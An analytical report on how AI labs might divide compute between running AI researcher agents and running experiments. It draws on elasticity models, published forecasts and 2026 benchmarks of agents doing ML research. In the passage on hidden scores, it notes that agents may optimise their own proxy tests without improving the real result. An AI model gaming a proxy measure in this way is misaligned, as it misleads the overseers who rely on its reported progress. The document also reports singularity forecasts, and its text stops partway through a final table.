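Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is exactly 1. A more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution or CES, allows other values:

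research output = [aN<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)E<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, plays roughly the same role as α did. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% more researchers per unit of experiment compute.

The last chip given to researchers adds output in proportion to aN<sup>−1/σ</sup> ÷ c, and the last chip given to experiments adds output in proportion to (1 − a)E<sup>−1/σ</sup>. Setting the two equal and substituting for N and E gives the best split:

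s ÷ (1 − s) = (a ÷ (1 − a))<sup>σ</sup> × c<sup>1−σ</sup>

The left side is the number of chips running researchers for each chip running experiments. On the right, the first factor reflects how much researchers matter, and the second reflects how much compute they use. When σ is 1, the second factor equals 1 and the best split is s = a, as before.

The weight a is harder to interpret than α because its meaning depends on the units. It equals the elasticity of output to researchers only when N and E are equal. Counting compute in blocks of ten H100e is convenient because Dean estimated that OpenAI had about ten H100s of experiment compute per employee in 2024. N and E are then equal when each researcher has one block. An AI researcher that runs on one H100e uses a tenth of a block, so c = 0.1. Setting a = 0.25 means that, at OpenAI's 2024 mix, 1% more researchers would have produced about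 0.25% more research.

If researchers can easily replace experiments, with σ = 2, the ratio is (1/3)<sup>2</sup> × 0.1<sup>−1</sup> = 1.11, and the lab should use 53% of its chips for researchers. If the two are poor substitutes, with σ = 0.5, the ratio is (1/3)<sup>0.5</sup> × 0.1<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.18, and researchers should get 15%.

In both cases, a researcher uses a tenth as much compute as the block of experiments that an OpenAI employee had. With σ = 2, the lab uses researchers in place of experiments because they need so little compute. With σ = 0.5, extra researchers soon have too few experiments to share, so the lab spends most of its chips on experiments. At the extreme of σ = 0, every researcher needs exactly one block, and neither input is any use without the other. The lab then uses one H100e in every eleven, or 9%, for researchers, whatever the weight a.

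### What spending reveals about a lab's beliefs

A lab that knew α could use it to set s. If the lab had chosen its split well, an outsider who knew s could also infer α. Cunningham and colleagues show more generally that when a lab minimizes the cost of its research, each input's share of that cost equals its elasticity.

At the best split, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. The last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, so an input's price is proportional to what one more unit would add. Spending on an input is therefore proportional to that extra output times the amount used. If doubling every input doubles research effort, these products add up to total effort. Dividing one of them by the total then gives the input's share of spending, and this fraction is also, by definition, its elasticity. The doubling assumption doesn't restrict the model,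 because research effort is an index and any diminishing returns can go into the separate step that turns effort into better algorithms.

For example, suppose a lab spends $10 million of a $100 million compute budget on AI researchers, and the elasticity of output with respect to researchers is 0.25. Moving another $1 million to researchers buys 10% more of them, which raises output by 2.4%. The lab also loses about 1% of its experiments, which lowers output by 0.8%. Moving more money to researchers keeps raising output until they get 25% of the budget.

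Salaries complicate the comparison because s covers only compute. If a lab spent 30% of its research money on staff, 63% on experiments and 7% on AI researchers, its s would be 10%, but it would be acting as if 1% more AI researchers would produce 0.07% more research.

The earlier estimate for OpenAI put researcher inference at one or a few percent of R&D compute, after 100-fold growth in six months. If that share was the right amount, OpenAI expected very little from running more agents. For it to have been right in both January and July, the elasticity must also have grown 100-fold. Better models may explain some of the growth in the share, but staff also needed time to get access to agents and learn what to do with them.

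A lab can also choose the wrong split. Cunningham and colleagues note that when firms fail to minimise costs, their spending still reflects what they believe each input is worth, but those beliefs may be mistaken.

The inference also fails when a lab can't buy more of an input at the going price. Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees. If so, the salary bill understates what another excellent researcher would be worth. This is less of a problem when comparing AI researchers with experiments, since a lab can usually move chips between them. Security rules can still limit how many chips go to one use, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

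Agents that build reinforcement learning environments produce training data too, so a lab might run more agents than their research alone would justify.

Outsiders could at least make the calculation if labs published the right figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track compute separately for experiments, internal inference, each stage of training and outside customers. They think this is feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs, although sorting jobs into categories would take work. They propose measuring compute in arithmetic operations, but chip-hours would be a better unit. A chip can perform far fewer operations in an hour of generating text than in an hour of training, so counting operations would understate inference's share of the cost.

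### What the forecasts assume

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives the most detailed published split. It shows these percentages of all the compute at a leading lab, with 2027 divided into quarters:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Data generation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
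| Experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Researcher inference | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Product serving | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess. In the formulas' terms, s is researcher inference as a share of the compute used for researcher inference and experiments combined. The forecast puts s at 40% in 2026, 30% in early 2027 and 15% at the end of 2027.

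In the forecast, the lab's total compute grows so fast that researcher inference rises from 160,000 H100e in 2026 to 900,000 in late 2027. Experiment compute grows even faster, rising 22-fold from 240,000 to 5.25 million H100e. Under Cobb-Douglas, this shift toward experiments would make sense only if α fell. With σ below 1, it could follow from the AI researchers becoming more capable, because the same amount of useful thinking would then take fewer chips.

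The lab in Greenblatt's thought experiment uses a fifth of its compute to run AI researchers. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the rest goes to experiments. If all of it does, s is 20%, more than three times Dean's 6%. If half does, s is 33%. Greenblatt chose the fifth to make the numbers concrete and did not derive it as the best split.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, defines an "automated coder" as an AI that could replace all of a project's human coders while running on no more than 5% of the project's compute. The 5% limit is part of a test of the AI's ability, so a lab with such an AI might still choose to give it more or less compute.

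Dean's 15% for late 2027 and the 20% version of Greenblatt's lab are close when measured on the same basis. With α at 0.25, Dean's split would produce 97% of the best possible output and Greenblatt's would produce 99%. The forecasts disagree much more about how fast research would go than about how to divide the chips.

### What counts as an experiment

Dean's figure of 4% for experiments in 2024 seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's work and describe the remaining 90% as experimental compute.

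Dean and Epoch AI use different categories. Dean's 4% covers tests of architectures and training methods. His table would count large trial runs and models that OpenAI never released as training, and it lists data generation separately. Epoch AI left trial runs out of its cost for final runs, and Denain and Wu list data generation as part of the remaining R&D spending.

The value of s depends heavily on which compute is counted as experiments. On Dean's figures for 2024, researcher inference was 1% of compute and experiments were 4%, so s was 20%. Dean also assigns 40% to training, but final runs were only about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. If the other 33 points went to trial runs and unreleased models, then experiments took 37% and s was under 3%.

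For the formulas, E should include any compute that a lab uses mainly to learn something. Dean's category is probably too narrow because it excludes large trial runs, which teach a lab whether its methods work at scale. The 90% figure is too broad because it includes compute for making training data. If a lab set s at 20% using one definition but measured its compute use with the other, it could think it was running several times too few or too many researchers.

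### Reasons to run fewer researchers

Dean held researcher inference at 6% because research labour would be abundant. But under Cobb-Douglas, even a lab with a million AI researchers should use a share α of its chips to run them. Abundance justifies a low share only if σ is below 1 or additional copies become less useful for some other reason.

One such reason is the loss from working in parallel. Suppose that N copies do only as much as N<sup>λ</sup> independent researchers would, where λ (lambda) is less than 1. The best Cobb-Douglas share then falls from α to:

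s = λα ÷ (λα + 1 − α)

Greenblatt's exponents, 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth to 200,000, are two examples of λ. If α were 0.5, a lab would divide its chips evenly between researchers and experiments without this penalty. It should use 41% for researchers if λ is 0.7, and 23% if λ is 0.3. Kwa's range of 0.12 to 0.35 already allows for diminishing returns to labour, so applying the penalty to those figures would count the diminishing returns twice.

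The penalty lowers the researchers' share only if it affects them more than it affects experiments. Running experiments in parallel also has limits. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that many experiments have to wait for earlier results, and that each training run has steps that must happen in order. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't make any one of them finish sooner. If the penalty were the same for researchers and experiments, s would go back to α.

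Trammell also argues that the number of researchers who can work together productively is limited at any given time, because they have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Better coordination tools, such as Anthropic's teams of agents, raise the limit. If a lab with 1 million H100e could coordinate only 50,000 copies, it should give them 5% of its chips even if α were 0.25. If the lab then grew to 10 million H100e without better tools, the best share would fall to 0.5%.

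Trammell thinks the similarity between copies of one model is a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. But AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than humans, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling when AI researchers take over from humans, though nobody knows how high it would go.

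Until AI can do every part of research, there is a simpler reason to give AI researchers a low share of compute. In Kwa's model, humans do only the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks limit how fast research goes. Once a lab runs enough AI to keep up with its staff, more copies add nothing. If AI could fully replace human researchers, having them too would barely change the best share. With α at 0.25, adding 3,000 humans to the lab with 1 million H100e would lower it only from 25% to 24.8%.

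### Reasons to run more researchers

The main argument for giving AI researchers a larger share of compute is that more thinking about the design and analysis of each experiment can make it more useful. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses "research taste" for the skills of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and predicts that improvements in taste will be the main driver of any rapid acceleration after AI takes over coding.

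The compute multiplier connects this argument to the best split. It measures how many times more experiment compute a baseline researcher would need to get the same result. If 1% more thinking raises the multiplier by ε% (epsilon) while experiment compute stays fixed, the best split is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = ε

At that point, 1% more researchers help as much as ε% more experiment compute, and the two use the same number of chips. For instance, if doubling the thinking raised the multiplier by 20%, ε would be about 0.26. The lab should then use 26 chips for researchers for every 100 it uses for experiments, which makes s 21%. If doubling the thinking raised the multiplier by only 5%, s would be less than 7%.

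Jaffe and Sherburn found that one model's multiplier rose as it used more tokens, which is a reason to give AI researchers a larger share of compute than a lab would if it treated thinking as a fixed overhead. But a more capable model that thinks better with the same number of tokens might raise the multiplier a great deal without giving the lab any reason to run more copies of it.

A lab can also change what it studies. One author of the AI Futures model expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to move toward research that depends less on experiments. For example, some work on faster chip code needs only short tests, while a new pretraining method may need large training runs. This shift raises α for the lab as a whole, so the best share for researchers could rise even if it stayed the same within each field.

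### Two estimates of σ

How far a lab should go in either direction depends heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can readily replace labour. In their first model, each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

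Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments can't replace each other at all.

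The next table shows results for the lab with 1 million H100e at several values of σ, with a held at 0.25 and c at a tenth of a block.

| Source of the estimate | σ | Best share for researchers | Experiment H100e per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, all years | 2.58 | 69% | 0.4 |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 37% | 1.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| Raw compute, different price calculation | 0.89 | 23% | 3.4 |
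| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 9% | 10 |

Whitfill and Wu consider their results qualitatively similar in all their checks, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered their first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The higher value means the inputs replace each other easily, while the lower one can't be distinguished from Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). The AI Futures model's median assumption, as METR reports it, corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which would put the best share at 22%.

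The data are weak as well. The two economists had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The data also cover only human labour, so the estimates may not hold for AI researchers.

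If the near-frontier model is right, the best share for AI researchers also depends on the size of the largest training runs. If those runs became ten times bigger, each researcher would need 100 H100e of experiments instead of 10, and the best share would fall from 9% to 1%. A lab that had also grown tenfold should then run only slightly more researchers than before.

Greenblatt doubts that researchers and experiments are such strict complements. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and both compute and labour have remained useful throughout. A commenter replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown, because the frontier had moved too. Greenblatt answered that a lab short of such experiments could choose a smaller frontier, such as training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and run many experiments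 close to that size, giving up perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this strategy was plausible but doubted that any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models. If that is right, some ideas need large experiments, no matter how carefully researchers plan them.

### Choosing a split without knowing σ

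A lab has to choose a split before economists agree on σ, but it can estimate how much output each choice would lose if its guess about σ were wrong. The table compares four splits for the same lab. Each figure is the split's output as a percentage of the output from the best split for that value of σ.

| Share for researchers | If σ is 2.58 | If σ is 1 | If σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 71% | 33% |
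| 9% | 69% | 90% | 100% |
| 25% | 85% | 100% | 83% |
| 69% | 100% | 66% | 34% |

A lab that uses 25% of its compute to run AI researchers never loses more than about a sixth of its possible output. Using 69% is much riskier, because the lab would lose two-thirds of its possible output if each researcher needed ten H100e of experiments. A cautious lab would probably choose a share between 10% and 25%, a range that includes Dean's figure for late 2027 and the lower reading of Greenblatt's.

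A share of 3% does badly in every column, even when σ is 0. There would be only 30,000 copies, each with 32 H100e for experiments. That is more than three times what each OpenAI employee had in 2024, and much of it would be wasted for lack of good ideas. The table assumes that each AI researcher can replace a human one while running on a single H100e. OpenAI's agents in 2026 still left nearly all the high-level planning to people, so this result doesn't mean that OpenAI was running too few of them.

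## Can more thinking by AI researchers replace experiments?

An AI researcher that thinks for longer might learn more from each experiment, or predict some results well enough to skip those experiments. In 2026, several groups published measurements relevant to how many experiments longer thinking can replace, all using tasks much smaller than frontier research.

### More thinking with the same experiments

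In the *TasteVal* benchmark, AI models and human experts direct the same AI coder on eight tasks, including selecting training data, training small language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score in half the GPU time has a compute multiplier of 2. If the model's final score differs from the baseline, the comparison uses the lower of the two.

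The best of the 20 models tested, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

To measure the effect of thinking alone, Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same model, Opus 5.0, at low, medium and maximum effort, and in a fourth setting called "Super-Think". Super-Think used maximum effort and didn't let the agent go idle during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

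| Setting for Opus 5.0 | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 18.9 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 25.1 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 22.9 | 3.4 |

The gain from the last step, from maximum effort to Super-Think, is smaller than the table suggests, because the rows may not all cover the same tasks. In a direct comparison on six tasks, Super-Think was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as maximum effort (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), so the last step might have had no effect. The evidence that thinking helps is stronger over the whole range, since the intervals for the lowest and highest settings don't overlap.

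The Super-Think rule requires at most 4.6 million tokens for a run of about 23 experiments. The agent could stop sooner when an experiment finished early, and it could also write more than the minimum.

The extra thinking changed how the agent worked. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would stop a run, and searched the literature much more widely. It cancelled almost three times as many experiments as it did at maximum effort but proposed about the same number. The agent therefore still relied on experiments, but it got more out of the same GPU time, partly by abandoning runs that were no longer worth finishing.

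Most of this thinking added no calendar time, because the agent did it while waiting for results. The Dublin agent waited much longer and was idle during those waits. A lab with enough chips could have an agent use that time to think.

Using a better model was still a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Super-Think's multiplier was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, but each Super-Think run cost 42% more. Super-Think improved the final results only slightly, so its main benefit was reaching a given score sooner.

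Nobody has found the point at which more thinking stops helping. According to Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, some models benefit from extra thinking only up to the most they used per task in training, while newer ones keep improving beyond that amount. Tillman expects labs to make even longer thinking useful through teams of agents and better management of long contexts. If so, later models may gain more from extra thinking than Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Opus 5.0.

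### Predicting results instead of measuring them

Thinking replaces an experiment most directly when a researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can do this, using 1,173 experiments from earlier *TasteVal* runs. Each model read the task, the description of an experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, then predicted that experiment's score.

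They divided each prediction's error by the typical change from one score to the next in the same run. Guessing that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.61. The same experiment gives slightly different results each time. By repeating 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that this randomness alone causes an error of at least 0.21.

The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, which puts their error near 0.4. An agent that accurate can probably rule out a change that would do serious damage, but it still has to run the experiment to choose between similar tweaks. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

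An agent has to run experiments to learn how much results vary by chance on a new task, and more thinking can't replace them. The strongest human experts measured this in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than the variation they had found. Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it needed to run more experiments to measure this variation.

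Models are also weaker at judging which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. At low effort it scored 48%, about the same as guessing, so more thinking helped here too. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody ran the projects to find out which were better.

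### When the easy gains run out

More thinking does little to help an agent that has run out of good ideas. METR (2026) studied this problem using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes.

METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

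To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other records from their code. METR settled on 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and had an expenditure horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300.

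These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% speedup cost only $1,000 in human labour, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speedup, so an agent gained about as much going from $5,000 to $10,000 as from $500 to $1,000, at ten times the cost.

METR explains this pattern with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. An agent finds the easy ones on a small budget. A second agent that continues from there has few left to find, so doubling the budget doesn't double the gain. In this model, humans overtake agents at larger budgets because they can still find the other kinds. The model also implies that earlier work by agents, unlike earlier work by humans, uses up an agent's advantage. The March record already contained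 some improvements made by agents, so some of the easy ones may have been gone before METR's agents started.

The agents' behaviour fits this account. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the step times already recorded in its training logs.

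Experiments accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents ran many of them wastefully because the chips were always available. By contrast, the two human contributors METR interviewed often tested ideas on a single chip. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, about 25 between them. One said that ideas, rather than compute, were the bottleneck.

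METR expects that a more economical setup would lower the agents' costs without raising their maximum speedup. Its data don't show what would have happened if the agents had spent the same money mainly on thinking, because their spending on tokens and experiments rose together.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Newer models may run out of ideas later than the ones it tested. On four *TasteVal* tasks, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than humans at lower cost, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets Jaffe and Sherburn observed. But Jaffe and Sherburn wrote those tasks from scratch, and no solutions exist online, so easy improvements probably remained. METR's agents, by contrast, started with code that dozens of people had spent almost two years speeding up.

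### Planning with a fixed token budget

An agent can also use tokens to decide which ideas to test. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which planning and execution share one token budget. One agent, the reflector, writes research plans, and another carries them out by coding, running experiments and analysing the results.

The system keeps its plans in a tree, where each new plan revises an earlier one. A tested plan receives a reward between 0 and 1, and a branch's value is the average reward of the tested plans in it. At each fork, the system picks a branch at random, with a probability proportional to:

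weight = value<sup>α</sup>, where α = 1 ÷ (fraction of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

An untested plan has no reward yet, so the system estimates its value by multiplying its parent's value by the square root of the reflector's rating. Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8, and beside it is an untested plan rated 0.25 whose parent also has a value of 0.8. The plan's estimated value is 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4.

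The system picks the untested plan a third of the time when the whole budget is left (α = 1), but only 6% of the time when a quarter is left (α = 4). It explores more early on because it will have many chances to use what it learns, and later it concentrates on what has worked. When the system arrives at a plan, it runs the plan if it is untested; otherwise, the reflector writes new plans based on the earlier result.

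Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, Karpathy's program, in which each attempt builds on the best version so far. Across 12 AI research tasks with the same token budgets, PrimeScientist's average reward was 10.3% higher, and it made 50.6% fewer attempts. If both systems exhausted their budgets, PrimeScientist used about twice as many tokens per attempt, including those for planning.

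This is good evidence that planning can replace some trial and error. It doesn't show how many chips planning saves, because the budget excluded GPU time and one attempt can include several experiments. Some of the improvement came from choosing plans better rather than thinking more. With the same agents and kind of tree, the adaptive rule did better overall than picking plans at random, always taking the best branch, or keeping α fixed.

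### What the thinking and the experiments cost

These findings are compatible because each group changed something different. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the experiment budget fixed and added thinking. METR increased spending on both, with most of it going to experiments. Yu and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed and used more of them for planning. Thinking longer could help an agent get more from each experiment, but its progress could still level off after a few thousand dollars of spending if both thinking and experiments only help it find the same kinds of ideas.

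The next table shows approximate costs. In the *TasteVal* rows, each run is assumed to have used its full 40 hours at $2.50 an hour. The human contributors' time is priced at METR's figure of $150 an hour.

| Research | Tokens or human labour | Experiments | Experiments as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 with a separate coder | $190 | $100 | 34% |
| *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 doing its own coding | $101 | $100 | 50% |
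| *TasteVal*, Opus 5.0 with Super-Think | About $300 | $100 | 25% |
| NanoGPT, a $10,000 agent run | $1,000–$3,000 | $7,000–$9,000 | 70–90% |
| NanoGPT, a record by a human contributor | $3,600 | $240–$320 | 6–8% |

The first two rows are a small test of whether more thinking can replace experiments. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding, it spent about half as much on tokens as when it directed a separate coder, and made roughly three times as many training runs within the same GPU budget. Its multiplier was nearly the same, at 0.80 compared with 0.84 with the separate coder. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the setups also differed in whether they included the coder and its monitors.

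These shares don't show the best way to divide a budget, because the researchers' choice of setup largely determined them. Anthropic's $18,000 alignment project is even less informative, since Anthropic didn't break down its cost into tokens and experiments.

### When an hour of thinking beats an hour of experiments

The extra thinking in a Super-Think run cost as much as renting an H100 for about 56 hours, and it added the equivalent of about 15 hours of experiments. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so a Super-Think run cost about $400, which is $139 more than an ordinary run with Opus 5.0 at maximum effort (about $262). With the extra thinking, 40 hours of experiments achieved as much as about 55 hours (1.38 × 40) would have without it.

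At these prices, the lab would do better to buy more experiment time. Thinking that costs as much as one chip-hour adds the equivalent of only 0.27 hours of experiments. Even at the top of the 95% interval, the gain would be 47 hours, less than the 56 hours of experiments the lab could buy instead.

But a lab that runs its own model doesn't pay list prices. If inference costs it 40% of the list price, the extra thinking takes only about 22 chip-hours. The break-even on a single chip is about 27%.

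The size of the experiments matters more. Planning a run on 100 chips might take an agent about as much thinking as planning a run on one, but improving the larger run saves 100 times as much compute. The table assumes that the same amount of thinking gives a 1.38-fold gain at every size.

| Chips used by each experiment | Experiment chip-hours gained | Gain per chip-hour of thinking at list price | Gain per chip-hour at 40% of list price |
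|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 61 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 122 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 27 | 68 |

More thinking is a better use of chips than more experiments when the gain is above 1. The gain passes 1 at about four chips per experiment at list prices, or two at the lower cost. Most frontier experiments use many more chips than that, so a lab running only a few large experiments should have its AI researchers think hard about each one.

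The figures also give a rough value for ε in the earlier formula for the best split. Spending on tokens rose by about 86% and the multiplier rose by 38%, so ε is about 0.5 and the best share of chips for AI researchers is about a third. The 38% is uncertain, so the best share could be anywhere from zero to 56%.

The comparison could change because the benchmark's multiplier measures time saved on one chip, where experiments run one after another. An extra 15 hours gives an agent more rounds of learning from its results, while extra chips only let it run more experiments in each round. Thinking that saves time may therefore be worth more to a lab in a hurry than the number of chip-hours saved would suggest.

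Second, Jaffe and Sherburn found in preliminary tests that better caching cut the researcher model's token costs about fivefold with no measured loss of performance. The savings would probably be smaller for Super-Think's additional tokens, because caching only makes it cheaper to reread old text, and much of the cost of those tokens comes from generating them.

### From small tasks to frontier research

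In *TasteVal* tasks, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score an agent sees is a good guide to its final result. Frontier researchers, by contrast, often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may be misleading.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scores and the scoring method in four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts in the baseline had seen their scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would do against experts who hadn't.

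Both models built their own tests in nearly every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. More thinking can help an agent design a test, but if the test is bad, the agent may use the extra thinking to improve its score on that test without improving the real one.

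The tasks may also require less originality than frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI researchers submitted, and it found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either. A 40-hour budget on one chip may reward combining known methods. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether longer thinking would produce a new idea.

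Small experiments sometimes lead to methods that work at scale. In an earlier note on NanoGPT, METR (2026) reported that the Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's weights, was used in the contest's third record and later in training the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the maintainer thought that the agents' adjustments to settings would be less useful for other models. An agent can succeed on a small task by fitting its solution closely to that task, and more thinking may improve the solution only for that task.

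Some ideas in AI research cost much more to test than others. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they learn how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model. Improvements to inference or to the later stages of training can be much cheaper to test. When tests are expensive, careful thought is more valuable, as in the calculation above, but an agent also has fewer results to learn from. The calculation assumes that the agent's judgement stays just as good with fewer results, which is most doubtful for the largest experiments.

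Forecasts depend heavily on whether the *TasteVal* trend holds at the frontier. Jaffe and Sherburn added this trend to the AI Futures model, assuming that every part of research taste improves as fast as the part they measured. The model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations.

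*TasteVal* also adds experimental taste to a model by Cunningham and colleagues. They had estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the actual figure at around 9%. On the *TasteVal* trend, each point also makes experiment compute about 15% more effective. If AI ran the whole lab, that would be enough to sustain acceleration for any γ above about 0.21, which covers most of the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

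## Does cheaper inference remove the limit or move it to experiments?

When AI researchers become cheaper to run, a lab can run more of them, give some of their chips to experiments, or do both. Suppose each researcher now needs only 1/k as many chips, while an experiment costs the same as before. If the lab starts at the best split and moves to the new best one, the constant-elasticity formula implies that its research output rises by a factor of:

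[s × k<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − s)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>, or k<sup>s</sup> when σ = 1

Here s is the researchers' share of research chips before the change, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. The researchers' new share is s × k<sup>σ−1</sup> divided by everything in the square brackets.

### A hundredfold fall in cost

Suppose a lab with σ = 0.5 uses 20% of its research chips to run AI researchers, and each researcher then comes to need only 1/100 as many chips. Since 100<sup>−0.5</sup> is 0.1, the square brackets contain 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82. Raising that to the power of −2 gives 1.49, so the lab gets 49% more research. The researchers' share of the chips falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%, but the lab runs about 12 times as many copies. Its experiments get 22% more chips.

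If running researchers took no compute, the first term would disappear and output would rise by a factor of 0.8<sup>−2</sup>, or 1.56. The hundredfold reduction in compute per researcher therefore already achieves most of the possible gain. About half of the gain from that reduction depends on moving chips to experiments. A lab that left 20% of its chips with researchers would have 100 times as many copies sharing the same experiments, and its output would rise by only 25%.

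The result is very different when researchers can replace experiments more easily. The table keeps the same starting share and hundredfold fall in cost. 0.87 is the AI Futures model's median assumption.

| σ | Research output | Researchers' new share | Output if researchers cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 times | 0.2% | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 2.4% | 1.56 times |
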